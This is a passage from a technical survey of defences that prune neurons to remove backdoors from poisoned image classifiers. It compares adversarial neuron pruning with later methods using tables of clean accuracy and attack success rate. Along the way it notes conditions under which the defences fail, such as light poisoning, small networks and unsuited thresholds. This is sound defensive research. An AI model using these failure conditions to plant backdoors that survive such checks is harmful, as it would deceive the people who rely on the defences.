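Wu and Wang therefore perturb γ and β in place of the weights and the bias, and move the masks in the same way. If s′ stands for the normalised sum, the neuron's output under perturbation becomes

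h = σ((m + δ)γs′ + (1 + ξ)β)

The worked example also applies here, with γs′ as the incoming signal and β as the bias. A mask of 0 removes everything except β, so the channel carries no information about the image. Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, argue that this is too drastic for small networks with few layers, where a channel that contributes to the backdoor may also carry information needed for the ordinary task.

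### Why a few hundred images may be enough

Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on 500 clean images adjusts about 22,000 weights per image, while ANP adjusts about ten masks per image. With fewer values to adjust, ANP is less likely to overfit the small sample. A mask can also only weaken an existing neuron, and rounding then restores full strength to the neurons that aren't pruned, so ANP can't build new features that happen to suit those 500 images.

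This makes it plausible that ANP needs little data, but doesn't establish how little. The quality of the masks depends on the perturbation, which also has to be found from the clean images. Chai and Chen examined this step separately in networks with a BadNets backdoor. When they had enough clean images, the perturbed network predicted the target label far more often than any other class. With ten images, its predictions were spread fairly evenly over the classes, so the perturbation no longer revealed the backdoor.

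The signal also failed in a small VGG network with six convolutional layers, even though a smaller network has fewer masks to set. Small size can't fully explain the failure. Xu and colleagues tested a network of only four fully connected layers, combining the perturbation with a filter that suppresses benign features. The backdoored version assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target label, compared with 419 for the benign version. The filter may account for some of this difference, so the two results are not directly comparable.

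### Sensitive neurons that have nothing to do with the backdoor

Wu and Wang conclude that the neurons sensitive to adversarial perturbation are "strongly related to the injected backdoor". But their experiment compared whole networks, so it shows that a backdoor makes a network more sensitive to perturbation, not that every sensitive neuron belongs to the backdoor. The benign network also made errors under perturbation, so it must have had sensitive neurons too.

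After 2,000 rounds of optimisation, they had to prune about one percentage point more of the neurons to bring ASR down than after shorter runs. They suspect that some sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor receive small masks late in the optimisation and are therefore among the first to be pruned.

Another experiment varied how thoroughly ANP searches for the worst perturbation in each round. The backdoor's trigger was a pattern of random colours blended faintly into the whole image, and the defender had 500 clean images.

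| Steps per search | Neurons pruned, ε = 0.1 | ASR, ε = 0.1 | Neurons pruned, ε = 0.4 | ASR, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 65.2% | 233 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 188 | 13.4% | 239 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 235 | 1.1% | 281 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 259 | 0.9% | 296 | 31.3% |

With the small budget, a single step is too weak to separate the backdoor neurons from the rest, and a better search fixes this, but with the large budget it makes the defence worse. The ten-step version then pruned 63 more neurons than the single-step version and still left much more of the backdoor in place. Wu and Wang explain that larger changes make many more neurons sensitive, so sensitivity no longer distinguishes the backdoor neurons. At least at this budget, ANP therefore works best with an imperfect solution to the maximisation in its objective. Wu and Wang made the single step with the larger budget their default, partly because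 it is also the fastest option, taking about 4 minutes compared with 16 for ten steps.

A defender could not have made this choice from clean accuracy, because with the large budget the ten-step version had both the highest clean accuracy of the four (94.3%) and the highest ASR. Wu and Wang suggest that defenders plant a known backdoor in a network of their own, choose settings by measuring ASR there, and use the same settings on the suspect network. In support of this, they varied α against three backdoors, and ASR stayed low up to an α of about 0.5 for all three. The suggestion still assumes that the unknown backdoor responds to the settings as the known one does.

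## What the tests of adversarial neuron pruning showed

Wu and Wang tested ANP on six backdoors and found that it removed nearly all of their effect and only slightly reduced accuracy on clean inputs. Another team later ran ANP with fixed settings on more attacks, datasets and architectures. In those tests, the results depended heavily on how many neurons ANP pruned.

### Six backdoors and 500 clean images

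Wu and Wang trained ResNet-18 networks on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training set and gave the defender 500 of the remaining images. They tested ANP against several backdoor attacks. BadNets uses a checkerboard trigger, and Blend uses a faint pattern of random colours. The input-aware attack uses a trigger that varies from image to image. One version makes the network classify every triggered image as "plane", and the other makes it classify each triggered image as the next class in the list. The clean-label attack and SIG leave all training labels correct and put the trigger only on images of the target class. The clean-label trigger is four checkerboards, one in each corner, and the SIG trigger is a pattern of stripes.

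Each table cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, both as percentages averaged over five runs. The two fine-tuning columns differ in learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.02 | Fine-Pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.7 / 100.0 | 90.5 / 11.7 | 87.2 / 3.0 | 92.2 / 5.3 | 90.2 / 0.5 |
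| Blend | 94.8 / 100.0 | 92.1 / 47.2 | 89.0 / 10.2 | 92.4 / 65.4 | 93.4 / 0.5 |
| Input-aware, one target | 93.9 / 98.5 | 88.7 / 1.0 | 84.9 / 1.7 | 91.6 / 20.7 | 92.6 / 0.9 |
| Input-aware, next class | 94.1 / 92.9 | 89.1 / 1.4 | 83.8 / 1.8 | 92.3 / 32.4 | 92.8 / 0.9 |
| Clean-label | 93.8 / 99.9 | 91.3 / 12.5 | 88.3 / 1.2 | 91.9 / 3.4 | 92.7 / 4.0 |
| SIG | 93.6 / 94.3 | 91.2 / 0.4 | 88.6 / 0.4 | 91.6 / 0.3 | 93.4 / 0.3 |

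ANP brought ASR below 1% in five of the six settings. It reduced clean accuracy by 1.47 percentage points on average, the smallest loss of any method compared. Fine-tuning at the higher rate brought ASR down to an average of 3.0%, against 1.2% for ANP, but reduced accuracy by 7.0 points. Mode connectivity repair, which takes a network from a path of weights joining two backdoored networks, reduced accuracy by 7.7 points and left an ASR of up to 35%.

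ANP did less well on two of the six attacks than its averages suggest. It lost the most accuracy, 3.5 points, on BadNets, which has the simplest trigger of the six. Fine-Pruning kept two points more accuracy there but had a higher ASR. On the clean-label attack, Fine-Pruning and the stronger fine-tuning both had a lower ASR than ANP, whose ASR also varied considerably between runs (mean 4.0%, standard deviation 2.8 points).

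Fine-tuning was far less predictable on Blend. Its ASR at the higher rate averaged 10.2% with a standard deviation of 20.6 points, which suggests that it failed in one of the five runs and almost removed the backdoor in the other four. The paper gives no standard deviations for the undefended networks, so the five runs apparently repeated each defence on a single backdoored network per attack. The results therefore show how stable ANP is on one network, but not how much its success would vary if the attacker trained the network again.

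### Fifty images and five thousand

Wu and Wang repeated the comparison with a tenth as much clean data and with ten times as much. The next table shows their results averaged over the six attacks, with clean accuracy first and ASR second. Without a defence, clean accuracy averages 94.0% and ASR averages 97.6%.

| Clean images | ANP | Fine-tuning, rate 0.02 | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.5 / 2.1 | 79.5 / 24.2 | 90.4 / 34.2 |
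| 500 | 92.5 / 1.2 | 87.0 / 3.0 | 92.0 / 21.3 |
| 5,000 | 93.5 / 1.9 | 85.3 / 1.7 | 86.7 / 2.2 |

ANP's advantage is clearest with 50 images. With that few, the other two methods left the Blend backdoor almost untouched, with an ASR above 99.9%, while ANP reduced it to 5.7%. Wu and Wang claim that ANP always brings ASR below 5% even with this little data, but their own Blend result is slightly above that. The standard deviation for Blend was 8.9 points, so some runs must have done considerably worse than the average. Their tables also give the same ASR for BadNets with 50 and 500 images, down to the standard deviation, so one entry may be a copying error.

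More clean data mainly protected accuracy, which fell by 6.5 points when ANP had 50 images and by 0.5 when it had 5,000. ASR did not improve in the same way. It was below 1% for five of the six attacks with 500 images, but for only two with 5,000. Wu and Wang do not explain this. They tested ANP's settings with 500 images, so those settings may suit that amount of data better than a larger one.

With 5,000 images, fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning matched ANP on ASR but had lower accuracy. Fine-tuning at either learning rate lost more accuracy with 5,000 images than with 500. Wu and Wang suggest that a network can fit 500 images easily and so keeps more of its original accuracy. Alternatively, the learning rates may have been too high for the larger set, in which case lower rates would have narrowed the accuracy gap.

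### What the perturbation contributes

Wu and Wang also optimised the masks for BadNets without any perturbation. None of the masks came close to zero, so a low threshold would prune nothing.

Masks learned without the perturbation still helped to identify backdoor neurons. When Wu and Wang pruned neurons in order of their masks, from the smallest up, ASR was low once about 5% of the neurons were gone, with or without the perturbation. This order removes backdoor neurons first even if their masks are only slightly smaller than the others. Beyond 5%, clean accuracy fell sharply without the perturbation but stayed fairly high with it. The perturbation therefore helps mainly by separating backdoor neurons from neurons needed for the ordinary task.

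They then varied one setting at a time on the BadNets network. ASR stayed below 4% for α up to 0.6, and clean accuracy was at least 90% for α from 0.1 upwards. With a small perturbation budget ε of 0.2, ASR was 7.45%, while very large budgets lowered accuracy because the optimisation no longer found good masks. They conclude that ANP works for α between 0.1 and 0.6 and ε between 0.2 and 0.7, and that it is "not sensitive to hyper-parameters" (the settings the defender has to choose).

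That conclusion is too broad. It is based on tests that changed α or ε alone and searched for the worst perturbation in a single step. As the previous section described, ten steps with ε at 0.4 left far more of the Blend backdoor in place than one step did. So a value of ε that is safe with one search method can be a poor choice with another.

The number of optimisation rounds mattered less. After only 20 rounds instead of 2,000, pruning the 4% of neurons with the smallest masks reduced ASR to 6.28%, with clean accuracy at 86.65%. Pruning more than 10% raised ASR again, because the masks had not yet fully separated the two groups of neurons. With 100 rounds this rise disappeared, and pruning less than 8% of neurons gave results comparable to those of the full run.

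Thresholds of 0.2 to 0.5 worked on four network designs: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2. On MobileNet-V2, however, the optimisation failed with the usual ε of 0.4, and Wu and Wang had to reduce ε to 0.2. A defender without the trigger could at least notice this problem, because a failed optimisation shows up in the error on clean images.

### Two neurons in one layer, 150 in another

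Some networks hold a backdoor in far fewer neurons than others. Wu and Wang planted a backdoor, triggered by a small square, in a network for handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers, one fully connected layer (in which every neuron has a separate weight for each output of the previous layer) and an output layer. They then used ANP to prune different parts of the network.

| Part that ANP could prune | Neurons pruned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
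|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.34% | 99.99% |
| All layers | 8 of 560 | 99.22% | 0.32% |
| Convolutional layers only | 2 of 48 | 99.04% | 0.43% |
| Fully connected layer only | 150 of 512 | 92.48% | 4.42% |

Pruning two neurons in the second convolutional layer was enough to disable the backdoor. Pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer left an ASR ten times as high and lowered accuracy by almost seven points. Wu and Wang suspect that neurons for a simple trigger tend to lie in the early layers. By the fully connected layer, the signal may have spread over many neurons that also help to recognise digits.

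A network made entirely of fully connected layers gave a similar result. ANP had to prune 560 of its 2,000 neurons to reduce ASR from 100% to 1.93%, and clean accuracy fell from 98.08% to 93.86%. The same kind of trigger on the same kind of picture was localised in one network and much more distributed in the other, so the architecture matters as well as the trigger. The tests used small networks and a single trigger, and Wu and Wang left the question to future work.

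### Independent tests in BackdoorBench

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested nine defences against eight attacks, using four image datasets, five architectures and five poisoning rates (the share of the training data that carries the trigger). Its first author, Baoyuan Wu, is not the Dongxian Wu who proposed ANP. The study took α, ε and the number of rounds for ANP from the ANP paper and gave the defender 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10.

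"BackdoorBench" did not tune each defence separately for every attack. Its *Supplementary Material* argues that a real defender has no rule for finding the best values, so sensitivity to settings should count as part of a method's performance. This makes the results more realistic than those from a comparison in which each method gets its best settings.

ANP removed backdoors from PreAct-ResNet18, a close variant of Wu and Wang's usual network, which most of the other defences failed to do. It also worked in most cases on DenseNet-161. Its results varied between datasets, although on CIFAR-10 they were good for all eight attacks. On EfficientNet-B3, it was less effective against SIG's striped trigger.

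Wu and colleagues count ANP as a success on VGG-19 in their main paper, but state in the supplement that they have no ANP results for this architecture. Their VGG-19 had no batch normalisation, and an author of ANP had commented on its code page that the method does not suit such networks. In *BackdoorBench*, an extended edition of the benchmark, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) again list ANP among the methods that need batch normalisation layers. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, normally use another kind of normalisation, so a defender would have to adapt ANP before using it on them.

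ANP sometimes worked better when the attacker had poisoned more of the data, although one might expect this to make a backdoor harder to remove. For SIG, it pruned 328 neurons at a 5% poisoning rate and 466 at 10%. After pruning, the network still grouped the triggered images together in its internal representation at the 5% rate, but separated them at 10%. Wu and colleagues reason that more poisoning makes the backdoor more pronounced, and its neurons therefore easier to identify. If so, weaker backdoors could be harder for ANP to find.

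The 2024 edition tested 16 defences against 12 attacks. ANP performed relatively well at all five poisoning rates, except against a few attacks. Most of the defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes. Wu and Wang's experiments covered only CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, so they could not have revealed such a drop.

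### Choosing a threshold without seeing the trigger

The threshold below which ANP prunes a neuron was the most difficult setting. In the supplement, Wu and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 0.6 on PreAct-ResNet18. The table below shows four of their cases, with clean accuracy first and ASR second. The white square is 3 by 3 pixels, the same size as Wu and Wang's checkerboard.

| Backdoor and dataset | No defence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
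|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square, CIFAR-10 | 91.3 / 95.0 | 86.9 / 8.1 | 87.5 / 2.9 | 85.4 / 1.2 | 80.2 / 0.4 | 70.3 / 0.1 |
| Stripes, CIFAR-10 | 84.6 / 90.1 | 84.7 / 25.5 | 83.1 / 12.9 | 81.7 / 8.0 | 80.2 / 4.0 | 78.5 / 1.1 |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 89.2 | 90.6 / 2.4 | 90.3 / 3.9 | 89.6 / 5.2 | 88.4 / 7.2 | 85.8 / 8.6 |
| White square, German traffic signs | 97.6 / 94.8 | 97.6 / 16.5 | 96.7 / 0.1 | 96.7 / 0.0 | 94.9 / 0.0 | 93.4 / 0.0 |

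Wu and Wang's threshold range of 0.2 to 0.5 does not work well on these networks. On the first network, a threshold of 0.2 left an ASR of 8.1%, and 0.5 lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. The training procedure, the poisoning rate and the trigger colours all differed from theirs, and any of these may have contributed.

Smaller triggers were even harder to remove. When the white square was a single pixel, its ASR without a defence was only 64.6%. Pruning with a threshold of 0.2 reduced clean accuracy by 12 points and the ASR to 38.1%. A threshold of 0.3 did better on both measures, reducing clean accuracy by 6 points and the ASR to 9.1%.

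Clean accuracy is a poor guide to the right threshold. On the traffic signs, a threshold of 0.2 did not reduce accuracy, so a cautious defender would have good reason to choose it, but the trigger still worked on one image in six. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would have lowered accuracy by less than one point and removed the backdoor almost completely. Pruning more neurons helps against three of these backdoors, but on the fourth, the input-aware backdoor, the same increase raises ASR, and a defender who lacks the trigger cannot tell which kind they have.

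The threshold can be chosen without the trigger by pruning until clean accuracy has fallen by a fixed amount, as in Fine-Pruning. The supplement lists such a rule for ANP, with a limit of 10% of the original accuracy, although according to the main paper the threshold was always 0.2. The rule would select 0.4 from the five thresholds in the table for the white square on CIFAR-10, and 0.6 for the other three cases. ASR would then be 1.2%, 1.1%, 8.6% and 0.0%, and accuracy would fall by between four and six points. This is safer overall than a fixed 0.2, but it selects the worst of the five thresholds for the input-aware backdoor.

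Wu and Wang suggested tuning on a known backdoor. A defender who planted the white square in a CIFAR-10 network would probably choose a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, where ASR is low and accuracy has not yet fallen far. If the suspect network contained the stripes instead, these thresholds would leave an ASR of 12.9% or 8.0%. Their evidence that different backdoors respond alike came from varying α, not the threshold. In the 2024 edition, Wu and colleagues likewise found that the pruning setting had a very strong effect on both ASR and clean accuracy, for ANP and two other pruning methods.

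ASR does not count triggered images that get a wrong label other than the attacker's target, so the benchmark also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly. For the white square on CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.3 gave a robust accuracy of 85.7%, close to the clean accuracy of 87.5%. For the stripes, a threshold of 0.5 reduced ASR to 4.0%, but robust accuracy was only 62.8%, so about a third of the striped images got a wrong label other than the target. Stripes cover the whole picture and may make it harder to recognise even without a backdoor, so these errors may not come from backdoor neurons that ANP missed.

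## Other ways to choose which neurons to prune, 2022–2026

ANP identifies backdoor neurons only by whether a small change to them makes the network fail on clean images. This sign becomes unreliable when the defender has very few images or the network is small. From 2022, researchers tried other signs, some of which need less data than ANP and some more.

### One image per class

Adversarial Weight Masking, the method that Chai and Chen proposed for very small samples, perturbs the images instead of the neurons and gives every single weight its own mask:

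minimise α · L(x; m ⊙ θ) + β · max L(x + Δ; m ⊙ θ) + γ · (sum of all masks)

Here θ contains all the weights of the network, and Δ is one pattern added to every image x. The maximum is over all patterns whose absolute pixel changes sum to at most τ. The first term is the clean loss, as in ANP. The second is the error after adding the most harmful pattern. In a network with a backdoor, the trigger causes errors very efficiently, so the search for this pattern is likely to find the trigger or a pattern with the same effect. The third term lowers all masks slightly, which shrinks weights that don't help reduce either of the other two terms.

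Chai and Chen search once for any pattern that causes errors, rather than searching for a trigger separately for each class as Wang and colleagues had, so they don't need to identify the target label. The final mask values stay between 0 and 1, so most weights become weaker without disappearing, and the defender doesn't have to choose a pruning threshold.

In their hardest test, the defender had one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, varied with random flips and crops. The table shows clean accuracy and then ASR for ResNet-18, both in percent.

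| Backdoor | No defence | ANP | Adversarial Weight Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.8 / 97.9 | 60.4 / 32.8 | 76.5 / 9.0 |
| Trojan, square trigger | 88.3 / 99.6 | 68.3 / 13.9 | 78.3 / 10.7 |
| Trojan, watermark trigger | 88.0 / 100.0 | 50.4 / 35.5 | 74.3 / 8.7 |
| Invisible trigger, first version | 88.2 / 100.0 | 63.4 / 22.5 | 69.9 / 10.2 |
| Invisible trigger, second version | 88.5 / 99.9 | 67.1 / 76.2 | 76.6 / 10.6 |

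Chai and Chen expect an ASR of about 10% even from a network without a backdoor, because such a network still gives some triggered images the target label. By that standard, their method removed all five backdoors. It also reduced accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points, which many users would find unacceptable. With 5,000 images, the two methods performed almost equally against BadNets on this network.

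They also tested their changes to ANP by adding them one at a time. With ten images and the BadNets backdoor, soft masks on individual weights raised accuracy from 53% to 73% and lowered ASR from 34% to 10%. Perturbing the images then raised accuracy to 80%. The third term of the objective is harder to justify, since with ten images it lowered accuracy for four of the five backdoors on ResNet-18.

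With ten images, Adversarial Weight Masking did better than ANP even though it sets about 11 million masks on ResNet-18. This casts doubt on the idea that ANP needs little data because it sets so few masks. A more important reason may be that a mask can only weaken what is already in the network.

Masking single weights also helped in the small VGG network where ANP had done badly. Against BadNets, with 5,000 images, ANP reduced accuracy from 86.0% to 77.3%, while the new method kept it at 83.6%. With only 50 images, however, the new method was unreliable, leaving an ASR of 45% for one of the invisible triggers.

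### No images at all

A trigger is a small change to the input that causes a large change in the output, so at least some neurons should react very strongly to small changes. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, estimate from the weights alone how strongly each neuron could react. They use the Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number C for which

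‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ C · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. F(x) is the neuron's output before ReLU, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If C is 5, changing the input by 1 can change the output by at most 5.

Computing C exactly for a neuron deep in the network is difficult, but an upper limit is easy to find. It is the largest factor by which the neuron's own weights can stretch their input, multiplied by the corresponding factors for all earlier layers. Neurons in the same layer share those earlier factors, so the method only has to compare their own weights. Zheng and colleagues arrange each channel's weights as a matrix to calculate its factor. If batch normalisation follows the channel, they first multiply the weights by the normalisation's scale.

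They then prune every channel whose factor exceeds

μ + u · s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the factors in that layer. The defender chooses u, which was 3 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. As an example, take the neuron from the first section with the weights (0.2, −0.4, 2). Its factor is √(0.04 + 0.16 + 4), or about 2.05. In a layer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the threshold is 1.9, so the method prunes this neuron.

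Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor by adding the trigger to test images and measuring how much each channel's output changed. The changes correlated strongly with the upper limits calculated from the weights, and most channels with extreme changes also had unusually high limits.

Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, pruning these channels reduced the average ASR from 98.7% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet, with u set to 5, ASR fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy fell by one point. The calculation took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

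The best value of u depends on the architecture. Zheng and colleagues found that values between 3 and 4 generally worked well, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work for the other networks. A defender with no data can't measure clean accuracy after pruning, so they would not notice if u was so low that pruning had ruined the network.

The method did much worse in later tests. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*, ran it with its default settings on PreAct-ResNet18, the variant of ResNet-18 used in BackdoorBench. ASR was still 95.2% for BadNets and 91.1% for Blend, compared with the 1.4% and 1.9% that Zheng and colleagues had reported on the ordinary ResNet-18. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that the method's assumptions may not hold for every architecture. One possible reason is that the upper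 limit describes a neuron's response to the worst possible input, which may not resemble the trigger. Ordinary neurons can also have large weights, and a backdoor spread over many neurons can work without any single one standing out.

### Traces of the poisoned data

The same team proposed two further criteria in 2022 that depend on how a neuron's values are distributed over many images. Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, look at the sum a neuron computes before ReLU. For a channel, they take the largest sum at any position in the picture. In most neurons, the sums for clean and triggered images follow nearly the same bell curve. In backdoor neurons, the triggered images form a second curve some distance from the first. If a share ρ of the training images is poisoned, the neuron's sums over the whole training set follow a mixture:

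(1 − ρ) · N(μ, σ²) + ρ · N(μ̂, σ̂²)

where N stands for a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the given mean and variance. The first curve describes the clean images and the second the triggered ones.

Two later studies found similar shifts. *UNIT* (2024) compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned images in a ResNet-18 and reported that the backdoor neurons had much higher activations for the poisoned images. *PBP* (2024) describes a shift in the backdoor neurons of malware classifiers. Such a shift can appear even in backdoor neurons that are not dormant on clean images.

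The first criterion is for a defender who has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which images are poisoned. It uses differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz

Zheng and colleagues rescale every neuron's sums to a variance of 1, then prune the neurons with the lowest entropy. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance, so a mixture of two separate curves has lower entropy than a single normal curve.

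The second criterion needs only the finished network and some clean images. Batch normalisation layers store the mean and variance that each neuron had during training, when the poisoned images were still in the data. The defender measures the same two numbers on clean images and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

log(s / σ) + (σ² + (μ − M)²) / (2s²) − 1/2

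Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation on clean images, and M and s are the stored values. The divergence is zero when the two pairs match, as they should for an ordinary neuron. Zheng and colleagues prune neurons with a large divergence.

Suppose a neuron's sums have a mean of 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If 10% of the training images were poisoned, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is 3.25, which gives a divergence of 0.28. If only 1% were poisoned, the stored values are 0.05 and about 1.25, and the divergence is 0.012. The neuron reacts to the trigger equally strongly in both networks, but in the second it is much harder to distinguish from a neuron whose clean statistics differ slightly from the stored ones by chance.

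Zheng and colleagues state that both criteria work only if clean and triggered images produce different means in the backdoor neurons. The second criterion also requires batch normalisation and statistics from the poisoned training run.

### Reconstructive neuron pruning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, deliberately damage the network and then observe which channels help to repair it. The defender has 500 clean images, as in Wu and Wang's main experiments. The procedure has three steps:

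1. Adjust all the weights to raise the loss on the clean images, and stop when accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.
2. Keep the damaged weights fixed, give every channel a mask of 1, and adjust the masks to lower the loss on the same images.
3. Return to the original network and prune the channels whose masks fell below a threshold.

If θ̂ stands for the damaged weights, the second step is

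minimise L(m ⊙ θ̂) over all masks m in [0, 1]ⁿ

Li and colleagues call the first step "unlearning", but its purpose is diagnostic, unlike that of machine unlearning. The defender discards the damaged network after finding the masks, and the unpruned channels keep their original weights.

The first step mainly damages weights that matter for clean images and leaves most of the backdoor intact. The damaged network then tends to assign all the clean images to the target label, which reveals that label to the defender. In the second step, the masks can weaken whole channels but can't restore individual weights, so the network has to recover using its existing channels.

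According to Li and colleagues, the network recovers by reusing backdoor neurons to replace the lost features, which lowers those neurons' masks. But a neuron with a mask near zero contributes almost nothing, so it is hard to see how it could replace anything. A simpler explanation is that the damaged network classifies nearly everything as "plane", and switching off the channels that favour "plane" effectively reduces its errors. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

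They did test whether both steps are necessary. These are their results for BadNets on CIFAR-10:

| Procedure | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.4% | 100% |
| Damage, then prune without recovery | 40.5% | 0% |
| Masks without prior damage | 93.4% | 100% |
| Damage, then recovery with masks | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Training on wrong labels, then recovery with masks | 80.6% | 3.6% |

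The third row matches what Wu and Wang saw when they trained masks without a perturbation. Li and colleagues compare their first step to an adversarial perturbation of the neurons, although that step is a single large change that differs from weight to weight.

The recovery step must make coarser changes to the network than the damage step. When the recovery step could also adjust individual weights, it largely reversed the damage and left the backdoor in place. Damaging whole channels and then repairing individual weights removed only part of the backdoor's internal signal.

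### How well reconstruction works

Li and colleagues tested the new method against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. It reduced the average ASR from 96.3% to 5.0% and clean accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. ANP left an average ASR of 14.3% and an accuracy of 90.6%. Much of the difference in ASR comes from one attack, for which ANP left an ASR of 74.8% and the new method 1.8%. Excluding that attack, the averages would be 8.7% for ANP and 5.3% for the new method. ANP had the lower ASR against three of the 12 attacks.

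The new method also pruned fewer neurons than ANP in all 12 cases. For BadNets, for example, it removed 41 and ANP removed 94. This suggests that ANP prunes many neurons the backdoor doesn't need, although the two methods did not always reach the same ASR.

The threshold still matters a great deal. For BadNets, Li and colleagues varied it as follows:

| Threshold | Neurons pruned | Clean accuracy | ASR |
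|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 93.4% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 92.8% | 95.5% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 92.8% | 81% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 91.2% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 86.9% | 0% |

Between 0.65 and 0.7, the backdoor almost disappears while clean accuracy changes by only about half a point. A defender without the trigger would see nothing unusual at 0.65. Li and colleagues avoid stopping too early by pruning until accuracy has dropped by about two points, which here would be at 0.7 or 0.75.

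They also restricted pruning to one part of ResNet-18 at a time. Pruning only the last of its four blocks of layers reduced ASR to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy. Pruning only the first block reduced ASR to 10.0%, but accuracy dropped to 73.4%. Pruning late layers therefore worked better than pruning early ones in ResNet-18, unlike in Wu and Wang's small digit network.

Weak backdoors caused the most difficulty. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training images with the BadNets trigger, the new method left an ASR of 5.3% and an accuracy of 84.8%, compared with 75.8% and 59.4% for ANP. With 250 poisoned images (0.5%), the new method reduced ASR to zero but accuracy fell to 56.3%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 77.3%. These results support the suspicion in BackdoorBench that pruning works less well against backdoors from lightly poisoned data. Li and colleagues think the backdoor neurons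 are harder to separate from the benign ones in such cases.

For two attacks with complex triggers that cover the whole image, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to less than 30% as the defender's clean data increased to 10% of the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that, with more data, the first step makes the method prune ordinary neurons by mistake. On EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, the method reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 65.6% even for BadNets, though ANP reduced it further, to 34.3%.

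### Pruning with triggered images

The methods so far try to work without the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues assume that the defender can use an existing trigger-reconstruction method to produce a triggered copy of each clean image. They calculate the network's error on these copies relative to the correct class. The backdoor causes most of this error, so they suspect the neurons that affect the error most.

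For each channel, they calculate the average size of the gradient:

ξ = (1 / N) · Σ |∂L / ∂wᵢ|

where N is the number of weights in the channel and ∂L/∂wᵢ is the rate at which the error L changes with the weight wᵢ. They prune the channel with the highest ξ, including its bias, and repeat the calculation on the pruned network. Pruning stops when clean accuracy falls below a limit or when the error on separate triggered images has stopped improving for a set number of rounds. Finally, they fine-tune the network on all the clean and triggered images, with correct labels on both.

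Ordinary training would use the same gradients to adjust the weights. Dunnett and colleagues argue that small adjustments based on little data can't undo what the attacker did to these weights, so removing the weights is more effective.

They compared the method with others, using 2, 10 and 100 images per class. The table shows clean accuracy and then ASR, both in percent, for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 10 images per class. The bit-depth attack reduces the number of colours in an image, and the low-frequency attack adds a smooth pattern.

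| Backdoor | No defence | ANP | Channel Lipschitzness | Gradient pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.8 / 94.8 | 84.2 / 0.1 | 90.7 / 95.2 | 90.0 / 8.7 |
| Blend | 93.6 / 99.7 | 86.0 / 12.4 | 90.7 / 91.1 | 89.0 / 8.3 |
| Bit depth | 91.5 / 99.9 | 85.2 / 0.8 | 90.0 / 5.5 | 91.5 / 37.6 |
| Low frequency | 93.2 / 99.0 | 86.2 / 1.2 | 91.3 / 98.5 | 90.6 / 11.8 |

ANP had a lower ASR than gradient pruning in three of the four cases, even though it used no triggered images. Gradient pruning kept three to six percentage points more accuracy, but some of that advantage may come from fine-tuning, which ANP lacks, rather than from a better choice of neurons. Fine-tuning on triggered images may also explain why gradient pruning restored the correct labels more often. With 100 images per class, both methods reduced the ASR of Blend to about 3.5%, but the network classified 72% of the triggered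 images correctly after gradient pruning and 60% after ANP.

The bit-depth backdoor remained a problem however much data the defender had, with an average ASR between 38% and 48%. The standard deviations were 20 points or more, so the outcome depended heavily on which images the defender had.

In the same experiments, ANP reduced the ASR of BadNets to 2.4% and kept accuracy at 84.4% with two images per class, one of them reserved for validation. It still failed with Blend, leaving an ASR of 47%. For BadNets, Chai and Chen had found an ASR of 33% and an accuracy of 60% with the same number of images for training the masks. Different networks and pruning settings may explain the disagreement, but ten training images are evidently sometimes enough for ANP.

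A more serious limitation is that the method needs triggered copies. Dunnett and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply where the defender can't reproduce the trigger faithfully, which Wang and colleagues could not do with the Trojan networks.

### Choosing the neurons to keep

In *CL-Guard*, a method published in 2026, Xiao, Huang and colleagues instead identify the neurons that the ordinary task needs and suppress the rest.

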